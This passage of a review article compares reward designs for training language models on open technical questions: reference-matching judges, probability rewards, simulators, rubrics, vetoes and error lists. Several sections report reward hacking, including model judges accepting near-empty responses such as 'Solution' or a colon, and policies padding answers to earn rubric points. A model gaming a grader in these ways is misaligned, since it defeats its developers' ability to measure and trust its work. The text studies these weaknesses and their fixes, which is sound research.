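The researchers then tried ten such responses on a range of judges. Some were phrases that begin a solution, and others were just a colon, a comma or a blank space. None contained an answer, so a reliable judge would have rejected them every time.

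| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst single case | Kappa with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Verifier from Su and colleagues (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Repaired verifier (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

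Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but still accepted two thirds of the empty ones. The agreement test used a model's attempts at the problems, which included few if any empty answers, so the high kappa did not reveal this weakness. Reinforcement learning exploits such gaps because it makes rewarded outputs more common, even a bare "Solution" that the policy first produced only a few times by chance.

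This doesn't invalidate the results of Su and colleagues. On their college-level questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, so a policy that had learned to output only that phrase would have scored far above the 35% they reported. Their own verifier was also much harder to fool than its teacher.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the verifier with more training data. They sampled 20,000 of the original questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically announces what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 examples and trained a new 7B verifier. It rejected nearly all the test phrases, although none of them appeared in the added data. On VerifyBench, a public test of such judges, the new verifier was almost as accurate as the old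 one, scoring 94.5% against 95.0%, and on the harder version it was more accurate, scoring 84.4% against 82.5%.

Other remedies were less reliable. Asking Qwen2.5-72B to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts cut its average error on the college-level questions from 51% to 5%, but raised its error on GSM8K from 88% to 96%. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, a case study in mathematics, also found that judges that reason first were highly vulnerable. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the answer and the reference, brought the error on GSM8K to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of more open questions, the error fell only from 62% to 50%, and Zhao and colleagues caution that judges often need the question in general reasoning. A judge grading engineering answers would usually need it too, since "95.6%" may be right as a mass fraction but wrong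 as a mole fraction.

A program could also check each answer before the judge sees it and reject any without a result in the prescribed place. That would stop a bare colon, but not a policy that learned to put something equally meaningless there. The repaired verifier is good evidence that developers can fix a known weakness with little effort, but weaker evidence about weaknesses nobody has found yet. Zhao and colleagues did not test phrases that typically come at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

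### Avoiding the free-form comparison

To keep a reference without needing a judge, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turn open questions into multiple choice. They use existing preference data, which pairs each question with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The policy sees the question and both answers in random order, reasons about them, and puts A or B in a box. A program then checks whether it picked the preferred answer. They trained on about 20,000 of these questions, leaving out those the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

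When the policy trained only on these questions, its answers to ordinary requests became very short. Mixing in a small number of ordinary prompts, graded by a conventional reward model and given a tenth of the weight, fixed this. With them, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 37.5 after training on the reward model alone and 32.7 before either kind of training. The gain was only 0.5 points for a model without prior training in reasoning. Direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on the same pairs without having the policy judge them, reached only 33.8, so the preference data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

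The seven benchmarks cover chat, creative writing and following instructions, so they don't show whether the method works for technical answers. One attraction for engineering is that an expert could pair an extractive distillation design with the impossible single column, rather than with a pervaporation design, so no sound design would count as wrong. But in existing preference data, the option labelled right may be the more fluent of two mistakes. A policy that can spot the impossible column would still have to learn to design a working plant.

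Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the policy itself as the measuring instrument. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer. A program removes the answer, puts the reference in its place, and reads off the probability that the policy assigns to each token of the reference after that reasoning. The reward is the average over the reference $y^*$, which has $|y^*|$ tokens:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{i \in y^*} p_i$$

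Good reasoning should make the right answer more likely. Averaging the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens works better than multiplying them, because one unlikely token can make the product very small. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When they trained with the length-adjusted product instead of the average, the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, was 33.5 rather than 55.4.

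Some references are easy to guess without any reasoning. The method therefore subtracts $r'$, the same average when the policy goes straight from the question to the reference, and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = \text{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

A policy that writes only "Solution" should earn almost no reward under this formula, because the word barely raises the probability of the reference answer. The opening that fooled Qwen2.5-72B is therefore unlikely to work here, though Yu and colleagues did not test it.

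Training Qwen2.5-7B with this method on 77,000 questions outside mathematics raised its average on four general benchmarks from 44.9 to 56.1. The improvement over other graders was modest, since rule-based rewards on the same model reached 54.7 and a system that used the General-Verifier reached 54.8. Mathematics scores also rose, for example from 63.0 to 78.0 on MATH-500, which suggests that reasoning skills may transfer between subjects.

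Yu and colleagues also checked the reward against human verdicts on 50 questions from a general dataset and 50 from a mathematical one. On the general questions, the rule ranked a right answer above a wrong one 61% of the time, and the General-Verifier did so 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The probability reward did better than both, even when a model with only half a billion parameters computed it.

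The method still depends on a single reference answer. Suppose the reference for the ethanol question is "molecular sieves", and the policy gives it an average probability of 0.4 before any reasoning. An argument for sieves might raise that probability to 0.9 and earn a reward of 0.5. A sound argument for pervaporation might lower it to 0.1 and earn 0 after clipping, the same as the impossible column.

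### Calculations and simulations as the reward

A calculation can be used to grade designs that nobody listed in advance, provided the question states what the result must achieve. FutureHouse, a research organisation, used this approach in training ether0, a 24-billion-parameter chemistry model released in June 2025. The model reasons in English and answers with a molecular structure. Some of its training tasks asked for a molecule with a given formula and certain chemical groups. Many structures may meet those requirements, and a short program can check any of them.

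A process design can also be checked this way, though it is harder. For the ethanol plant, the developer could require 99.5% purity and 99% recovery. The policy would write its design in a fixed format, a program would build it in a simulator, and the design would earn a reward of 1 if the simulation converged and met both targets. The developer would have to choose the property method, because the policy could otherwise pick the ideal one, which does not predict the azeotrope.

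Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. DeepSeek's run needed about 5.3 million grades. At ten seconds per simulation, a thousand copies of the simulator running in parallel would produce them in about 15 hours, although commercial licences for that many copies could be expensive.

A bigger problem is that simulators model some types of equipment in more detail than others. Steady-state simulators such as Aspen Plus have detailed standard models of distillation columns, but generally not of molecular sieves, which work in cycles, or of pervaporation membranes. Engineers often represent these with simple splitting blocks. A sieve design would then meet the purity target because its author entered that purity as an input, while the simulator would calculate the purity of an extractive distillation design from how the column is designed and run.

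Suppose a policy writes 16 sound designs, eight with sieves and eight with extractive distillation. All the sieve designs pass, but four of the extractive distillation designs fail to converge and are rejected. Under GRPO, each accepted design gets an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. The extractive distillation designs average −0.58, so training steers the policy away from extractive distillation for reasons unrelated to engineering. Failure to converge doesn't prove that a design is bad, as the open recycle streams in the acetic acid simulation showed.

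Simulation suits narrower tasks better. A developer could train a policy on cases like those in CeProBench, where only the settings of a fixed flowsheet vary. The competing answers are then simulated with the same models, so model errors are more likely to affect them equally. The developer still has to decide how to weigh yield against cost, and the policy would optimize for that weighting even where an owner would disagree with it. Pass marks for purity and recovery are safer than a continuous score, because GRPO can turn a 1% difference in simulated cost into a strong preference, even though the difference may be well within the simulator's error.

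### Sound answers that differ from the reference

The strongest objection in chemical engineering is that a reference penalises good alternatives, as the spread among the experts' flowsheets suggests. Graders could store several references and accept a match with any of them. If the references include molecular sieves, extractive distillation and pervaporation, the three sound ethanol designs pass. But every added reference gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. If each comparison wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, and the errors are independent, using five references raises the false acceptance rate to about 23%, which lowers specificity from 95% to 77%. A good design that is new to the experts also still fails.

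Another reply is to replace questions that have several good answers, such as "How should this plant dry its ethanol?", with narrower ones, such as "How much water must the drying step remove?", which has only one answer if the question gives the feed, the recovery and both purities. A developer could break much of a design into such questions, and a policy that learned to answer them all correctly would be a better engineer. But the reward would not cover how the policy chooses between workable designs, which is a large part of an engineer's job.

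Grading against a reference can also pass bad work. The verifier from Su and colleagues compares only the end of an answer with the key, so a response that ends in "molecular sieves" would match even if it sized the beds far too small. This risk is lower for exam questions, where the answer is usually the whole point, than for designs, where the conclusion may be the easiest part to guess.

Writing reference answers also takes expert time. DeepSeek's run went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. If an engineer needed 15 minutes for each reference answer, the time Laub and colleagues allowed for a flowsheet, writing them all would take 52,000 hours, or about 30 years of one person's work. A smaller run is more realistic. Su and colleagues trained on 30,000 questions in their main experiments. At the same pace, writing references for that many would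 take one engineer a little over four years, or a team of four or five about a year.

Supporters can fairly answer that grading by hand would cost far more. DeepSeek's run used each reference to grade about 26 answers, and a developer can use it again for the next model. Exams and textbooks also supply many free references, but their coverage is uneven. Su and colleagues include chemical engineering among their subject labels, but it is not one of the most frequent subjects in their test set. Exam writers also avoid questions with several defensible answers. For those questions, an expert's answer may be more useful for writing a list of criteria than as a key to match.

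## The case for grading against written criteria

Engineers who would dry ethanol in different ways still agree on much of what a good answer contains. The process has to get past the azeotrope, its masses have to balance, and it can't rely on an ordinary column at atmospheric pressure. A rubric can list these points and leave the choice of process open. Supporters of rubrics argue that a judge can check each point more reliably than it can rate the whole answer.

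A judge rating a two-page design from 1 to 10 has to decide what matters, check all of it and weigh the faults against each other. Two careful judges could do this differently. But checking whether the design mentions the azeotrope mostly just requires reading it. In their survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call criteria like this atomic, because the grader decides only whether something is true of the answer, not to what degree.

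A rubric can also separate essentials from details, which is hard to do by comparing an answer with a reference. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A policy correctly defined a leiomyoma as a benign growth of smooth muscle cells, but the judge rejected its answer for leaving out where these tumours usually occur, which the reference answer included. A rubric could make the location an optional item with a small weight.

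Partial credit also helps with hard questions. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a policy gets a question right 10% of the time and writes a group of eight answers, all eight will be wrong 43% of the time. The policy learns nothing from such a group if the grader only marks answers right or wrong, but a rubric can still be used to rank the eight answers. A developer can also trace each low score to the criteria behind it.

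### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI built a training method on this idea in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science, all with reference answers. For each science question, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini the question and reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. They used GPT-4o in the same way for the medical questions. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. About 43% of the science questions are on chemistry, but engineering isn't among the topics.

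The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. With explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and a program adds up the weights. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. At 7.5 criteria per question, explicit aggregation would have required about 40 million verdicts for the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's run, compared with one rating per answer for implicit aggregation.

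The explicit score is the weight of the positive criteria that the answer meets, plus the weight of the pitfalls that it avoids, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} w_j m_j + \sum_{k \in N} |w_k| a_k}{\sum_{j \in P} w_j + \sum_{k \in N} |w_k|}$$

$P$ is the set of positive criteria and $N$ is the set of pitfalls. $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $a_k$ is 1 if it avoids pitfall $k$ and 0 otherwise.

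Suppose a rubric for the ethanol question gives 5 points for naming the azeotrope, 3 for closing the mass balance and 2 for recovering the solvent. It also includes a pitfall, weighted −4, for claiming that an ordinary column is enough. Ignoring the minus sign, the weights add up to 14.

| Answer | Azeotrope (5) | Mass balance (3) | Solvent recovery (2) | Avoids the claim (4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
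| Sound, but omits solvent recovery | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Thorough, but claims an ordinary column suffices | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Names the azeotrope and stops | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| Empty page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

The thorough answer might describe extractive distillation and then add that a taller ordinary column would do the same job more cheaply. An engineer would probably reject the answer for that last claim, yet it scores higher than a short answer with no errors. If these four answers form a GRPO group, their advantages are +1.10, +0.42, +0.08 and −1.61, so training makes the fatal claim more likely.

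The empty page's score of 0.29 is less of a problem than it looks, because the advantages depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. If a developer instead subtracted 4 points for the claim and divided by the 10 positive points, the scores would be 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0, and the advantages would be exactly the same. The pitfall's weight relative to the other criteria matters more. It would have to exceed 5 to put the thorough answer below the short one, and exceed 10 to put that answer below the empty page.

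The wording of pitfalls also matters. Gunjal and colleagues state that they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns points. But their instructions for medical rubrics asked for pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one published example is meant to penalise an answer that does not mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. If a judge checked whether an answer fits that description, it would mark the bad answer as a match, and the formula would reward it. Anyone reusing such rubrics should check whether each pitfall describes a good answer or a bad one.

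### Essential criteria and vetoes

Supporters can reply that points earned elsewhere should not make up for failing some criteria. A veto sets the reward to 0 if an answer contains a fatal error. With a veto on the ordinary column, the four answers above score 0.86, 0, 0.64 and 0.29, and their advantages become +1.25, −1.36, +0.60 and −0.49. Training now discourages the thorough wrong answer most and reinforces the short correct one.

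Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a similar gate at Huawei. Their judge gives each criterion no credit, half credit or full credit. An answer gets a reward of 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so additional criteria count only for answers that pass this gate. Wherever possible, a program makes the final check. For the ethanol mass balance, the judge would copy the product flow from the answer without seeing the target of 99.5 kg an hour, and a program would compare the two numbers.

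They tested the method on questions about images, training on three public datasets. The resulting models averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained on the same data with verifiable rewards alone. The improvement is modest, and because the method changes several things at once, the results don't show how much the gate contributed.

A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. After special training, the Huawei judge graded 95% of criteria correctly. If its errors are independent and a question has four essential criteria, a perfect answer passes all four only 81% of the time and otherwise scores 0. In a plain weighted sum, one wrong verdict changes the score only by the weight of that criterion. The gate also removes some of the benefit of partial credit, because when every answer in a group misses an essential point, they all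 score 0 again.

Vetoes therefore suit a few errors that engineers agree are fatal and that a judge can easily recognise. Even then, the wording has to be exact. For example, a veto on answers that propose a single ordinary column has to specify atmospheric pressure. Requiring answers to name the azeotrope would be a poor essential criterion, because an engineer might propose a column followed by molecular sieves without using the word.

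### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on Likert ratings, where the judge scored the whole answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In one version the judge saw only the question and the answer, and in another it also saw the reference answer.

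The implicit rubric reward did best, beating the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench (medical conversations graded on physicians' criteria) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry). Its lead over the rating with a reference was small but consistent. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

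GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned which features that model scores highly. The multiple-choice test mostly avoids this problem, and the gain on it was much smaller.

These results support written criteria more than they support yes-or-no questions. The criteria seem to have helped more by telling the judge what to look for than by providing a way to calculate the score. In the best method, the judge considered the whole list and gave a single rating, which is the kind of holistic judgement that rubrics were supposed to replace. Adding up separate verdicts did less well overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. In another experiment, removing the importance labels raised the score on a HealthBench subset from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

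Rubrics also made weaker judges more accurate. The researchers had a model write a slightly worse version of each of 3,027 clinician-approved medical answers. Judges of every size chose the approved answer more often with a rubric, and small judges improved most. The effect on training was less consistent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

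#### A million science questions

Chen, Lin and colleagues applied rubrics on a much larger scale. Their dataset, Dr. SCI, combines four public collections into 1,006,701 questions in eight subject groups, which include chemistry but not engineering. About 461,000 questions have answers that a program can check. For each of the other 545,000, OpenAI's o3 wrote a rubric from the question and the reference answer. The rubrics have an average of 14.5 criteria, of which an average of 4.3 are essential.

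The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was first trained to imitate a million solutions written by stronger models. The researchers chose solutions that added as many new four-token sequences as possible, to expose the model to many styles of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then began with questions that a larger model had solved in six or seven of eight attempts. Once the model being trained answered a question correctly more than 90% of the time, a harder question replaced it. For the reward, a program graded the checkable questions, and a 4-billion-parameter judge model graded the open ones against their rubrics.

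The rubric reward includes an extra term for the final answer, which the judge compares with the reference. This term has a weight of 4.0, compared with 1.0 for an essential criterion. With these weights, rubric points can still make up for a wrong final answer, although Chen, Lin and colleagues say the separate check prevents this. In their published example, a biology question, the 14 criteria have a total weight of 11.0, so a response that met all of them but had a wrong final answer would score 11/15, or 0.73. The researchers also mention an optional gate that generally caps the reward at 0.5 unless the final answer is right.

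The finished model scored 63.2% on GPQA-Diamond, up from 36.7% for the base model. On GPQA-general, which contains the same questions rewritten without answer options, it rose from 5.6% to 32.4%. Imitation produced most of both gains. After imitation alone, the model scored 59.2% and 26.3% respectively, so reinforcement learning added 4.0 and 6.1 points.

A smaller experiment compared different rewards, starting each run from the same model.

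| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Judge compares answer with reference | 100,000 open | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Weighted rubric alone | 100,000 open | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric plus final-answer check | 100,000 open | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Program checks answer | 100,000 verifiable | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Program and rubric combined | 100,000 verifiable, 53,000 open | 54.2 | 24.9 |

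On the open questions, the rubric with a final-answer check worked better than either a rubric or a reference alone. Checkable questions still produced a better multiple-choice score than open ones. The combined reward scored highest on both tests, though it used about 50% more questions. The gains on GPQA-general are uncertain because another table in the paper gives a different starting score, 24.6, for what appears to be the same model. The ranking within this experiment is more trustworthy than the size of any improvement.

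The researchers attribute the plain rubric's weaker result partly to policies that padded their answers to collect points, and partly to the rubric's narrow range of scores. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 across 1,000 responses, compared with 0.24 for their own reward. A narrow range lets one grading mistake outweigh a real difference between two answers, though it doesn't by itself weaken the updates, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group.

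Other groups have had limited means of checking these results. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (September 2026) trained on a public reproduction of the same collection because the official dataset was not yet available.

#### A rubric from about 100 expert judgements

Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, wanted to train models for finance with very little expert time. They had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries on a scale from 0 to 2 and explain each grade. They drew four criteria from the explanations: whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeps important names and numbers (0.25), makes the query more specific (0.25) and is cleanly written (0.15). They planned to check the judge's scores against the experts' grades before training, then combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of how well each query retrieved the right documents.

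Although finance motivated the method, they tested it on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Without any rewriting, the search found an answer among its first three results for 71.9% of questions. Training on the automatic measure alone did not change that figure, but adding the rubric raised it to 73.6–74.0%, depending on the rubric's weight. Two model judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher, at 0.755 on average instead of 0.743.

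The experiment qualifies the argument from partial credit. A graded reward gives the policy something to learn from, but what it learns depends on what the grades measure. A hit-or-miss reward gave different scores within only 6.5% of groups, while the finer automatic measure did so in 41.4%, but the finer measure still did no better than leaving the queries unchanged.

The experiment doesn't show how much the experts contributed, because it includes no rubric written by a model alone. A capable model might have proposed the same four criteria. One rubric was enough because every item was the same task, whereas the generic list Gunjal and colleagues tried had to cover thousands of different questions. A chemical engineer could perhaps write one rubric for a family of similar problems, such as separating azeotropic mixtures, and add a few criteria for each case.

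### Who should write the criteria

Experts can write rubrics themselves, but writing them for a large dataset takes a lot of work. According to Chen, Han and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. The Dr. SCI rubrics contain about 7.9 million criteria. At only one minute each, writing them would take one expert about 76 years of work.

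To compare the alternatives, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested each version on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | Score on held-out medical conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Rating without a reference | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
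| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |

A rubric that a model wrote from the question alone was about as useful as showing the judge a reference answer. Giving the rubric writer a reference added 3.9 points, which brought the result roughly level with the physicians' rubrics. It was 1.1 points higher, but that lead means little because what looks like the same configuration scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics helped less than supplying a reference. Without references, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%.

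For a developer with limited expert time, this favours having experts write reference answers and letting a model turn them into criteria. But the evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians had vetted many of the answers. The reference answers in the science datasets have more mixed origins. *Who Teaches Which Token?* notes that models wrote the ones in NaturalReasoning, one of the sources for both datasets. A rubric based on such an answer may contain no expert judgement.

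A short reference answer also leaves the model to supply most of the rubric. For one question in the science set, the whole reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. o3-mini expanded this into seven criteria. The rubric even repeats the word "immulcifiers" from the question, presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers, and lists an explanation of their effect as important. With the training weights, an answer that reversed the solubilities, and so also failed to justify the difference, could still score 0.68 by meeting the other five criteria.

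A poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen, Han and colleagues cite evidence that poor rubrics can mislead reward models and make grading less accurate. Their survey also describes a compromise in which a model drafts the criteria, an expert corrects them once, and a model then does the grading. In one such project, sharing the corrected rubric also made human graders agree with each other more.

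An engineer's correction would matter for the ethanol rubric because its criterion on solvent recovery assumes extractive distillation. Molecular sieves use no solvent, so a complete and sound sieve design can't earn those 2 points and scores 0.86. If a group contains two such designs and two equally good extractive distillation designs that score 1, GRPO gives the sieve designs an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The rubric is then biased toward one process, as a single reference answer would be, even though no criterion names a preferred process.

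The engineer could change the criterion to require an explanation of how the plant regenerates or recovers whatever removes the water. A sieve design would meet it by explaining how the plant dries the beds, and an extractive distillation design by including the solvent column. A pervaporation design still wouldn't meet it, because its membrane needs no regeneration, so the criterion would need an exception. Each revision takes only minutes but requires someone who knows the alternatives the reference answer left out.

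## The case for giving the judge a list of known errors

An engineer has to correct the rubric for each question separately, but many mistakes recur across a field. A policy that proposes drying ethanol with one ordinary distillation column will probably propose the same for isopropanol, which also forms an azeotrope with water. Supporters of error lists would collect such mistakes once and have a judge check every answer for them.

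*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) argues that general language models often miss errors in long or specialised reasoning when the prompt gives only abstract guidance. The researchers, from Amazon and Johns Hopkins University, expect a model to do better when the prompt describes specific errors, and they think a few hundred graded answers can reveal the typical ones. They call the resulting list a rubric, but it covers a whole field instead of one question and contains only errors. They test the idea on chemical engineering, mathematics and code.

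Building a list of known errors takes few expert answers. The chemical engineering list came from 636 graded traces. If an engineer spent 15 minutes writing a reference answer for each of those questions, the work would take 159 hours, or about a month. At the same rate, the 30,000 questions in Su and colleagues' main experiments would take more than four years. Once the list exists, the judge can grade answers to new questions without a reference answer.

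### How the list works

A model first compresses each trace into a summary. Reasoning models explore before settling on an answer, so a trace might start with a single ordinary distillation column and switch to molecular sieves because the mixture forms an azeotrope. A judge that counted the abandoned idea as an error would reject sound work. The summary therefore keeps only the steps that influenced the final answer.

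A model then examines the wrong traces. It receives the question, the compressed trace and, where available, the correct solution, and it identifies what could have led to the wrong answer. Weir and colleagues want only catastrophic errors, meaning errors that make a wrong final answer highly likely. Each item on the list has three parts:

- **Description:** fewer than 25 words on what the error is. For the ethanol question, this could be "Assumes an ordinary distillation column can purify a mixture beyond its azeotrope."
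- **Keyword:** a broad label such as "distillation". If the keyword doesn't fit a trace, the error shouldn't be able to occur in it.
- **Verification details:** instructions for recognising the error. Here they could tell the judge to look for a target purity beyond the azeotrope with no solvent, pressure change or second separation method.

Another model call groups related keywords, which roughly halves their number. In chemical engineering, this left 296 items under 90 keywords. Going by the published error rates, about 296 of the 636 training traces were wrong, so the list has roughly one item per failure. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) also derives its error categories from models' mistakes, but has a model add a category only when a new defect fits none of the existing ones, which should keep the list shorter.

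To grade a new trace, the judge first picks the keywords that fit the trace's summary. In a second call, it sees only the items under those keywords, each with the trace it came from as an example, and decides which apply. It rejects the trace if any item applies and accepts it otherwise.

Under this rule, any one item can cause the judge to reject a trace, so the risk of a false rejection grows with the number of items checked. The list has an average of 3.3 items per keyword, so a trace with six keywords would be checked against about 20 items. If each item had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the judge would reject about 40% of correct traces with that many keywords.

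### Six more correct verdicts in chemical engineering

The chemical engineering questions came from a large public collection. In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 2.8 million questions based on web documents. The model also wrote reference answers for the 82% of questions where it judged that the document supported one. No humans annotated the data, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the references may contain some noise. About half of the questions have references of ten words or more, which are typically short summaries or useful clues.

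Weir and colleagues used existing DeepSeek-R1 answers to these questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, graded each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. A version of the same model then wrote the error list from the training traces and judged 158 test traces without access to the references. For comparison, it also judged them using a plain prompt about whether the reasoning led to a correct answer.

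The list raised the judge's specificity from 0.777 to 0.825 and its balanced accuracy from 0.679 to 0.712. These figures are consistent with a test set of 103 wrong traces and 55 right ones. The table uses those totals to convert the published rates for several versions of the judge into counts.

| Judge | Wrong traces rejected (of 103) | Right traces accepted (of 55) | Share of accepted traces that were wrong |
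|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80 | 32 | 42% |
| Plain, told that the trace is only a snippet | 80 | 34 | 40% |
| Plain, shown only the first 75% of the trace | 92 | 25 | 31% |
| Error list | 85 | 33 | 35% |
| Error list, without compression | 62 | 33 | 55% |
| Error list, with a second check of each match | 51 | 45 | 54% |

With the list, the judge rejected five more wrong traces and accepted one more right one, a gain of six correct verdicts out of 158. Over a third of the traces it accepted were still wrong. Gupta and Joshi measure how much of the training signal remains as recall plus specificity minus 1, which rose from 0.36 to 0.43.

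Chance could explain a gain of this size. The totals don't show how many verdicts changed, but suppose 20 did, with 13 becoming correct and 7 becoming wrong. If the list had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur 26% of the time.

Weir and colleagues noticed that the plain judge tended to accept any trace that seemed to have reached a final answer, whether or not the answer was sound. Telling the judge that it was seeing only a snippet, a simpler change to the prompt, produced two of the six extra correct verdicts without a list or graded failures. With the last quarter of the trace hidden, the judge caught more wrong answers than it did with the list, but it also rejected more than half of the right ones.

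It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the list, because the plain judge read the full trace while the judge with the list read a summary. When the judge with the list was given full traces, it rejected only 62 wrong ones, far fewer than the plain judge, although the researchers had to cut some of those prompts to fit the model. None of the six prompts they tried without a list used the summary. A plain judge reading summaries might have done as well as the judge with the list, or better.

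#### What counted as a wrong answer

In this experiment, an answer counted as wrong if the grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found it inconsistent with a reference written by another language model. No chemical engineer graded the answers. If 5% of the 158 labels were wrong, about eight traces would be mislabeled, more than the list's entire gain. The grader and the judge also came from the same model family, so they could make the same chemistry errors, although only the grader was given the references.

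A poor reference can do more damage here than in ordinary grading, where it would affect only one question. Suppose the reference for the ethanol question names molecular sieves and R1 proposes pervaporation. The grader marks R1's answer wrong, and the model that builds the list has to find an error in that answer. It might write "Chooses a membrane where adsorption is required." That item would then count against sound membrane designs in every later question under the same keyword.

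An engineer could catch many of these items by reading the list. Checking all 296 would take about ten hours at two minutes each, which is little time for a list that a developer might use on thousands of questions. The review would also add expertise that the published experiment lacks.

### Recognising an error from its description

The method assumes that a judge can recognise an error once someone has described it. Weir and colleagues tested this by having the judge grade the 636 training traces. Although the list included errors taken from the wrong traces in that set, the judge rejected only 66.2% of those traces, compared with 67.6% without the list.

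The list still raised balanced accuracy on the training traces, from 0.662 to 0.703. This set is four times as large as the test set, so the gain is some evidence that the list helps. But the gain came from the judge accepting more right answers (about 74% instead of 65%), while on the test set the list mainly helped the judge catch wrong ones. If the only problem were that judges don't know what to look for, the list should have improved detection most on the training traces, since it described their errors.

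The researchers conclude that the judge can't reliably find these errors again without the correct answer. This may be partly because the list doesn't supply all the knowledge needed. An item about azeotropes prompts the judge to check for one, but a judge grading the aniline process would still need the information that phenol and aniline form an azeotrope, and at what composition.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) found that the wording of an error's definition can matter a great deal. It examined one type of error, in which a model notices a required detail of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models solved mathematics problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked their solutions for the error. Native speakers then judged 179 of these solutions. Their agreement with Claude (Cohen's kappa) was 0.93 on whether the answer was right but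 only 0.09 on whether the error had occurred.

The error was recognisable, because a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on the cases where they reached a definite view. Beesetty then gave Claude the instructions written for the human reviewers, which had a narrower definition, an example and a yes-or-no question. Claude's agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. This is encouraging for error lists, since rewriting a definition is much easier than training a new judge. But the developer would need human verdicts on at least a sample of the 296 items to know which ones to rewrite. Claude also had the reference answer, which a judge working only from an error list would not have.

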